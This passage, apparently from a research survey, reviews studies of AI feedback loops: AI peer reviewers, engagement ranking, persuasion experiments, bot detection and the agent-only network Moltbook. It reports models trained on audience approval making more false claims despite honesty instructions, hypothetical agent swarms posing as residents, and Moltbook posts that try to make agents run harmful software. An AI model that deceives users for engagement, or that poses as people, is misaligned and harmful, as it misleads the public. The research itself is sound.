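| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

This strongly supports using AI as an extra check. People can be very bad at this task. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. But the figures don't show how many of the system's other criticisms were wrong, and a long list of complaints will catch more real errors than a short one. An LLM also planted the errors and another model judged whether the review had found them, so the test would miss errors that LLMs neither think of nor notice.

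### Do AI reviewers favour AI papers?

In the tests described earlier, LLMs often preferred machine-written product descriptions, so a similar bias in peer review would not be surprising. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for it in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word frequencies to estimate LLM assistance in both. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10, seem to show this bias.

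| | Human-written review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

The extra leniency disappeared when the researchers took the quality of the papers into account. LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not those papers were LLM-assisted, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. Suppose an LLM-assisted reviewer adds one point to any weak paper and nothing to a strong one. If 25% of human-written papers and 63% of LLM-assisted papers are weak, the differences exactly match those in the table without any favouritism.

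Leniency is a problem because a conference has to tell papers apart. When Sharma and colleagues had LLMs write whole reviews on their own, the scores bunched together and barely separated good papers from bad. People who used an LLM to help with their reviews did much better. Bunched scores can make reviewers look consistent. If every reviewer gives every paper a 6, they agree perfectly, but their scores don't help the area chair choose between papers.

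Models also differ in where their scores cluster. Leysen and colleagues had six AI systems rate 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. The strictest gave an average of 3.95 out of 10 and the most generous 8.43. Three of the six rated at least 96% of the papers "weak accept" or better, which is little help to a conference that has to choose about 27% of them. Their rankings also differed, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. A paper's fate could therefore depend heavily on which model a reviewer uses. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether models agree with each other more than people do.

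That study mainly tested whether AI reviewers penalise authors for being honest about using AI. The researchers changed only the statement about AI use in each paper. Disclosing help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. All six systems gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three marked papers down significantly when it described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments. In a simulation with a single AI reviewer, the significant penalties for the agent statement caused an additional 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers to be rejected. Authors who learn of this will be tempted to understate what the AI did, and organisers would then lose one of their few sources of information about it.

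### What is known before acceptance and after

Software can catch some errors before a paper is accepted or rejected. It can look up references, rerun code that the authors supply, and check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. These checks do not depend on a reviewer's taste, but they leave out most of what readers care about, such as whether an experiment would work in another laboratory or whether anyone will build on the idea. That usually becomes clear long after acceptance, when other researchers try to repeat the experiment or use the idea.

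Developers therefore tend to test AI reviewers against past decisions. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, validates an LLM's score for manuscripts against the outcome of peer review. A model that does well on such a test can predict what reviewers like. Even that result is hard to interpret, because two human committees agree about 75% of the time, and a program that rejected every paper would also agree with a committee 75% of the time if the committee accepted a quarter of them.

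Acceptance decisions can also shape what later models treat as good research. ICLR leaves every paper online with its reviews and decision, while the public records of NeurIPS and ICML are mostly accepted papers. A developer can train one model to write papers like the accepted ones and another to score papers as the reviewers did. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites an automated system, AI Scientist-v2, that wrote a paper scoring above the average acceptance threshold of an ICLR workshop, a smaller event with its own reviewers. At Agents4Science, an experimental conference, AI agents were both authors and reviewers, though people contributed to the final decisions.

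Reviewers in this loop play the same role as the verifier in the experiments on model collapse, where the model ended up with whatever assumptions were built into the verifier. Later models will learn polish if reviewers reward it, and will be trained on few examples of failure if conferences mostly publish successes. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 85% of published results are positive. It suggests that AI reviewers trained on these results may be poor at recognising flawed work, but says this is still untested.

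The delay before replication makes such errors harder to remove. Suppose 10% of accepted papers are wrong and it takes three years to expose each one. At ICML's 2026 rate of 6,552 accepted papers a year, nearly 2,000 wrong papers from that conference alone would be circulating unmarked at any time, and developers release several generations of models in three years. A conference could get some of this information sooner by paying to replicate a random sample of accepted papers. Fifty replications would be enough to estimate a failure rate of 20% to within about 11 percentage points. Developers could also test AI reviewers against the results, rather than against earlier reviewers' opinions.

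## Social feeds where software writes, ranks, imitates the public and moderates

A social network starts ranking a post within seconds, while a conference takes months to judge a paper. Suppose a man who lives off advertising revenue asks an LLM to write a post about a plan to close a local hospital. Ranking software shows it to a small group and uses their reactions to decide who sees it next. Someone with an interest in the dispute has an AI agent run several hundred accounts, which like the post and reply to it, posing as worried residents. Other software checks whether the post breaks the rules and whether the accounts belong to people. Real residents can't tell which replies came from their neighbours, and their reactions influence what the ranking software promotes and what the man asks the LLM to write next.

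Researchers have tested the ranking on real users and the writing mostly on simulated ones. They know least about the automated crowd.

### Ranking by predicted reactions

In April 2023 Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement for each user and tweet, including retweeting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A system can combine such predictions into one score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A careful post about a hospital with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. An angry version with a 3% chance of each scores 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33. The angry version ranks higher even though it is less likely to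 be liked and many of its replies may be complaints.

The posts people react to can differ from the posts they say they want to see. To measure the difference, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking software had chosen for each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference in ratings between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary.

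| Participants' rating | Software's choice compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People only slightly preferred the tweets the software chose to those in the other set, and for political tweets they preferred the other set. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone comparing one random tweet from each set would prefer the software's choice about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political tweets. The software was good at getting reactions, though, and Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it chose what they saw.

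The audit covers two weeks on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit may also understate the software's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the software has shown them, and writers learn what it promotes, so the software partly shapes the "latest tweets" too.

The researchers simulated a feed based on what people say they want by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets according to whether the person wanted to see more like them. The tweets in the resulting feed expressed more happiness and less anger. The feed also contained less partisan material, but nearly all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without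 the other side's tweets being filtered out in this way. Results on a real platform could differ because it has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, perhaps including more civil ones from the other side.

### Writing whatever gets a reaction

A feed that rewards reactions also rewards anyone who can provoke them with little effort. "AI slop" is the usual insult for the result. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI-generated video, with 186.5 million views, in which a poor ginger cat loses his wife to a rich white one. TikTok's rewards programme pays creators mainly for popularity, with a threshold of 100,000 views in the past 30 days, so even people who despise such videos have a reason to make them.

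In autumn 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds of generated video. A year later, Li and Banks called Sora 2, the model behind OpenAI's feed, "now-defunct", and mentioned Vibes only because critics blamed it for lowering the quality of people's feeds. The end of Sora 2 is weak evidence that people don't want generated video, because its clips had spread widely on other social networks. Some showed dead celebrities such as Robin Williams, whose families objected.

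Platforms disagree about whether to treat AI-generated content differently from human content. YouTube's chief executive made managing AI slop a priority for 2026, and Pinterest added tools to filter out generated images. A Facebook vice-president said the platform treats slop the same as human content, so people who like or share it will see more of it. People who don't want it can press "Not interested", but research cited by Li and Banks found that this often seems to have no effect.

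The cat video's maker had to guess what viewers would like. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) automated the guessing, using two small open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice and on predicting the comments. Finally, they had GPT-4o check messages on 1,024 new subjects for false claims.

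| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from the fifth row, where false posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. In the first row they rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance, and in the last row they fell. The false claims were often small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

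The models made these errors even though they were instructed to stay truthful, so telling a model to be honest may not be enough when its training rewards something else. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, sales pitches again became more misleading and campaign statements more populist, but disinformation in the election task barely changed on average.

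Models wrote the messages, chose between them and judged whether they were false. The researchers ran one test with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as the simulated customers. This supports using the simulation to judge which pitch sounds better. It doesn't show how customers would react to false claims, because simulated customers never receive the product. A real buyer who receives a plastic case advertised as silicone can return it and leave a bad review.

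When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election data, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Crowds of invented people

The hundreds of worried residents in the hospital example are close to what *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls a malicious AI swarm. The paper defines this as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they arrive, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older bot networks were fairly easy to catch because they posted near-identical messages on a schedule.

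A swarm could do damage without persuading anyone by argument, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. Fifty agents posing as residents and objecting in different styles look like fifty independent opinions. Their likes could also mislead the ranking software. The agents could post several versions of a message, keep whichever got the best response, and repeat. This is roughly El and Zou's training loop with real people as the audience.

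Much of the article is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms rank, pay and moderate. The cases they say have already happened are more limited.

- Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter relied on people. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.
- Deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings and images of people, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A deepfake can mislead people without any coordinated accounts.
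- The Pravda network copies articles in bulk for machines to read, but doesn't hold conversations with anyone.

None of these meets the definition of a swarm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Those operations would be a closer case, but even they need not involve agents that coordinate with each other.

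Before the 2024 US election, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that disinformation was far harder to spread than to produce, and that generative AI did nothing to make spreading it easier. One of its examples is a crude AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it. A swarm might make spreading disinformation easier by building up its own followers and likes, but its accounts would have to avoid detection long enough to gain them.

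### How well a model argues

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations to find out whether AI persuades better than skilled people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

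| Persuader | Preparation | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, own choice of issues | 8.3 |
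| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to rely on information | about 13 |

No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI average, despite prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

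The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This test can't separate the effect of the claims from that of length or speed, but across groups the number of claims closely tracked the shift in opinion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a larger share of the claims was false.

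An account that sends 294 words in under a second is obviously not a person, and participants rated the slower AI as more human-like. An attacker who wants accounts to pass for people would therefore have to slow them down and lose about 4 points of persuasive effect. The slower AI would still be roughly as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the attacker could use it in any number of conversations at once.

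Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to tailor their messages to each community, but it is unclear how much that would add. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better than general messages, and a larger study in which personalisation had only small effects.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, while someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a reply after three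 words. An attacker would have to get people to answer, and to reach them repeatedly or shortly before a vote.

### Moderation, labels and wrongly flagged people

Platforms receive too many posts for people to check, so software estimates the probability that each one breaks a rule. A typical system removes posts with a very high probability, leaves up those with a low one and sends some of the rest to human moderators. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published policies of 40 social platforms in spring 2025. Just over two-thirds explicitly covered AI-generated content, mostly by extending existing rules to it and labelling it. Fewer addressed whether creators could earn money from it, although the hospital post in the example was made only to earn money. The study didn't measure how well platforms enforce their policies.

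Platforms get the information for labels from uploaders, detectors, or hidden data that an AI tool attaches to a file. China requires labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, the European Union requires them on deepfakes and on AI-written text about matters of public interest. Attackers can avoid tools that attach hidden data. In research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Readers would not learn from a label on the hospital post whether anyone plans to close the hospital, but they could learn this from a Community Notes correction if raters on both sides approved it.

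To find fake accounts, platforms look for groups whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. Even a good detector can accuse a large number of people, because most accounts belong to people. Suppose a network has 100 million accounts and a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. (All these numbers are made up.)

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots caught | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged accounts |
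|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500,000 | 900,000 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,900,000 | 980,000 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 190,000 | 998,000 | 84% |

Between 900,000 and a million people would lose their accounts if the network suspended everyone it flagged. False alarms matter most where real cases are rare, as with AI-text detectors on government websites. A network that removed most of its bots would therefore have to become more careful about suspending accounts.

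A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the middle row, another test with the same error rates would leave 1,805,000 bots and only 9,800 people flagged. Human reviewers spending two minutes on each account would need 96,000 hours to do this second check. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. Real residents who paste the same protest message would look coordinated to software and perhaps to a moderator. Human reviewers also have biases. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers' judgements of fake LinkedIn profiles depended significantly on the apparent demographic group of the person shown.

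The network could instead flag only the most suspicious accounts, but then more bots would survive, and attackers would learn to stay just below the threshold for flagging. Setting that threshold when attackers adapt is a problem for control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest giving engagement that seems synthetic less weight in ranking and revenue-sharing. A person flagged by mistake would lose some influence over what others see but could keep posting. They also propose ways for people to prove they are human while posting anonymously, though they acknowledge that many people have no identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Platforms may be reluctant to search thoroughly for bots, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue.

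### Using an LLM to calm a feed

The same technology can also rank posts by something other than likely engagement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). The 1,256 people who completed the ten-day experiment installed a browser extension that sent their feed to an LLM before they saw it. The LLM scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four counted as polarising.

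After three days without changes, the extension moved polarising posts far down one group's feed and added more to another group's feed. Each group had its own control group, whose feed was unchanged. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder.

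These changes are small, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the posts probably caused the change, because participants were randomly assigned and seeing fewer or more of the posts had similar effects in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this effect was no longer detectable after the experiment.

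Earlier experiments that switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed found no effect on polarisation. That change removes engagement ranking but keeps hostile posts by anyone the user follows. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the hostile posts, which may explain the different result.

They suggest that a platform could do this at little cost to its business, because none of the differences in engagement was statistically significant. The evidence for this claim is weaker. People in the calmer group reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. Those differences may be due to chance, but a platform would certainly notice losing more than a third of its reposts.

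The extension cooled people's feelings by adding only about 11 posts a day. A platform's owner could deliberately do the same, and few users would realise. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, even though they had installed the software themselves.

Users could run such a tool according to their own preferences. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* points out that someone who told it to favour reliable medical sources might get a much more accurate feed than a commercial platform's, while someone it steered towards unreliable ones might adopt fringe beliefs faster. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which happens more often. Platforms have withdrawn much of the access researchers once had, partly because users' posts became valuable as AI training data. Piccardi and colleagues got around this by working inside volunteers' browsers,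 but had to ask them to use X only on the web.

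## Moltbook: a social network where only AI agents post

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a social network where every account is supposed to belong to an AI agent and people may only watch. Automated accounts on X or Facebook, by contrast, pose as people. As on Reddit, agents write posts in topic communities, comment on them and vote them up or down, and the votes add up to a "karma" score for each agent. Agents use the site through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a site without opening its web pages.

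The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that stays active on its owner's computer and uses an LLM to carry out tasks. Once its owner signs it up, an agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Matt Schlicht, the founder, had his AI assistant write the site's code. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, he left moderation to a bot called Clawd Clawderberg, which welcomed newcomers, deleted spam and banned accounts.

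### How many agents, and whose?

Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta bought it, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted only 184,909 that had posted or commented by 6 October. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered in the first days, an average of 88 each.

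Wiz could count them because Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database exposed 1.5 million API keys, over 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone with a key could post as the agent it belonged to. Moltbook went offline, secured the database and reset every key.

That repair didn't stop owners from posting through their own agents' accounts. Moltbook also added a test that agents had to pass before posting, but a person could solve it by hand or with an LLM. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the site had no bot farms, because nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had only one agent. However, 98.8% of those X accounts still had the default picture and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

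Meta confirmed the purchase on 10 March 2026, and Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined its AI research division. The site is still running, but the number of agents active each week has fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000 during the launch. In early October, agents were still adding about 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

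### Timing as a test of human control

Moltbook became famous for screenshots of agents claiming consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Some researchers took the site's description at face value. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, says there are no human users in the interaction loop. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) instead tried to work out which posts people had prompted.

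Li's method relies on the agents' schedule. At launch, agents checked the site every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt one at any time. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5. Li treated anything below 0.5 as autonomous and anything above 1 as human-influenced.

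The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over the first fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

These shares probably overstate human control, because an agent can check the site on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of its checks, its expected coefficient is about √(1 − *p*). That is 0.71 for an agent that posts on half its checks and 0.95 for one that posts on a tenth of them. Neither agent would count as autonomous, although nobody had prompted either one.

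The shutdown after the database leak causes a bigger problem. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour shutdown and ten times after it, that one gap would raise its coefficient to 1.5, and the agent would be classed as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps under one second, but not the gap from the shutdown. Moltbook also changed the checking interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, which would make a regular agent's record look irregular. In Li's three-day windows after the restart, between 39% and 48% of agents looked autonomous.

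Li checks the method mainly by looking at which authors returned after the shutdown. Among those who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that people returned first. But Li also attributes the later rise in regular posting to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. These explanations conflict. Moltbook had also reset every key, so all agents needed an owner's help to return. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on.

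### Who started the viral themes?

Li searched for the first post on each of six themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of posts after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humanity | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
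| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

The conclusion about hostility rests only on its decline after the restart. But "my human", a phrase from Moltbook's own instructions, declined more than three of the themes Li attributes to people did. A decline after the restart therefore can't show that people were behind a theme. Knowing who first posted about a theme doesn't settle its origin either, since hundreds of agents may have taken up an idea that one person planted. For Crustafarianism, Afisha Daily reported one user's claim that his agent had invented the religion while he slept.

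Other evidence gives better grounds for doubting the screenshots. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites, traced several of the most viral ones to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. The most famous examples are therefore poor evidence of what agents do by themselves, though his findings don't show how much of the ordinary traffic people prompted.

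People also influence the posts they don't prompt. Owners write files that set an agent's personality, interests and posting rules, and Moltbook writes the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to compare agents' behaviour before and after known changes. After the site capped new agents' activity on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, Moltbook issued a new checklist with an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Other changes to the site may have contributed, but this comparison is a better test than guessing from the timing of posts. A researcher could go further by running agents with known instructions and prompting only half of them.

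### Wide discussions that rarely go deep

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of agents whose posts drew comments never commented in their own threads. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds. They describe most threads as flat, meaning that every comment replies directly to the original post. De Marzo and colleagues looked at larger discussions and found that most had at least some replies to comments.

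| | Zerhoudi and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 9 March | 27 January to 6 October |
| Posts collected | 1.3 million | 4.2 million |
| Threads used to measure depth | At least 1 comment | 25 to 99 comments |
| Flat threads | 85.6% | 13.2% |

The choice of threads explains much of the gap, because a thread with one comment is always flat. Zerhoudi and colleagues' crawler also missed some nested comments, and De Marzo and colleagues excluded threads flooded by spam bots, although those threads held about half of the comments they had collected. Even in the larger discussions, the median depth was only three levels. As discussions grew, they attracted more replies to the original post, but their reply chains barely got longer.

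When one agent commented to another, the other rarely commented back. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 3.3% of links between agents ran in both directions, and Li found 1.09%. Li's figure may be lower partly because the crawler collected only 11.6% of the period's comments, and a two-way link shows up only if it caught a comment in each direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their result with 22% to 60% on human platforms, but the 22% refers to Twitter users who follow each other, which takes much less effort than exchanging comments.

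Upvotes were highly concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of them. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes, and the account with the most karma had written only four posts.

On Moltbook, as on human sites, a few posts attract very large discussions while most get little attention, and interest fades with a post's age at a similar rate. These similarities are weak evidence of social behaviour, since a feed that keeps showing agents the busiest recent posts could produce them even if no agent understood what it read. However, a discussion ten times as large has only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

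### Norms without conversation

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a month of activity by 148,000 agents, that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement. They found that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts covered a broad mixture of subjects, and that 64.6% of the comments they analysed had no argumentative connection to what they replied to.

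Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a norm. Feng and colleagues group norms with templates. An agent can copy the format of recent posts without talking to anyone, so a community could have a recognisable style without any conversation. Another early study found that agents had organised themselves into communities by theme, but it analysed the communities' descriptions. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the posts and found none about travel in the travel community.

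Their evidence that agents almost never disagree is weaker. Software classed only 0.01% of replies as conflict, but the same team's toxicity labels put 3.1% of posts and comments in a category for insults and harassment. Insults don't always involve a disagreement, but the software probably missed some quarrels. Mediafax relays one quarrel in which a user dismissed another's thoughts on Heraclitus as those of a chatbot that had read some Wikipedia.

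The network studies also depend on how they define a link between agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) links agents through direct comments in one network and through participation in the same discussions in another. Two agents linked in the second network may never have replied to each other.

### Harmful posts and absent downvotes

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used an LLM to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days. It labelled 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were labelled manipulative, a category that the researchers warn may include too much. The malicious posts, which a security specialist reviewed, made up 1.48% of the total and included scams, attempts to steal credentials, and instructions meant to make agents run harmful software.

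A few operators produced much of this material. Two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 harmful posts in a single day, about a sixth of the total. Li reports that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. These made up 32% of the comments collected up to then, though Li describes them as 32% of the site's comments. Agents posted 3.86 million comments over the full two weeks.

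10a Labs didn't measure whether agents obeyed malicious posts, so we don't know how many resisted. At least some agents discussed the danger, since 113 of the posts with more than 50 comments concerned untrustworthy code and security incidents. Nobody has shown that these discussions protected anyone.

Agents rarely downvoted harmful authors. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the ten authors with the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes per downvote, compared with about 196 across the whole site. But agents rarely downvoted anything, so this is only weak evidence that they approved of harmful posts in particular.

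### What a vote could tell anyone

A Reddit user who upvotes a recipe may have cooked it, but an agent can't have, and its upvote may only show that it was instructed to vote. Until March, Moltbook recommended upvoting in its background documents but not in its checklist for agents. It then added an instruction to the checklist to upvote anything they "genuinely enjoy", and over the next few days the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

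Some owners have a stake in what their agents post, but often not in whether it is true. In the largest community, 64.1% of posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. If agents voted to promote their owner's token, the votes would reflect what the owner wants to sell, and more votes wouldn't make the token a better investment.

Only 1,729 of 971,325 links led to Wikipedia or the research archive arXiv, so links brought in little information from reference sources. Technical advice has the best chance of being checked against reality, because an agent can try a suggested repair on its owner's computer and see whether the program runs. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that many agents also work as coding tools and personal assistants. If they reported which repairs had worked, their comments would add evidence from outside Moltbook. None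 of these studies checked whether such reports were accurate or whether accurate ones rose in the ranking.

### Later agents, different conditions

The poor conversations of early 2026 partly reflect the agents' instructions. Until about 1 March, the checklist didn't include answering comments on their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues saw no increase in post authors returning to their threads after that change, but they had only four days of data from then on, too few to rule out a later effect. Better models, longer memory or a task that requires cooperation could also change how agents behave. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that in May and June 2026, agents taking a timed test used public wikis to pass each other questions and answers, although nobody had asked them to cooperate.

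## Can the course of such loops be predicted?

So far, most of the evidence about feedback loops has come from running them and watching. Several groups have instead written equations for such loops, to work out beforehand whether a loop will settle and where. (Each group uses its own symbols, so some letters change meaning from one part of this section to the next.)

### Predictions that change what they predict

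*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The bank later retrains its model on loans that the old model influenced.

A model is at a stable point if it has the lowest possible error on the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is at an optimal point if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

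The two points can differ, as in this example adapted from the paper. Suppose a streaming service predicts that viewers will watch a suggested crime drama with probability 0.5 + *θ* and a suggested comedy with probability 0.5 − *θ*. Left alone, viewers would watch 70% of the crime dramas and 30% of the comedies. But the service displays a film more prominently when it predicts more interest in it, so the real probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2*θ* and 0.3 − 0.2*θ*. Each retraining sets the new *θ* to 0.2 + 0.2*θ*. Starting from zero, *θ* goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches 0.25.

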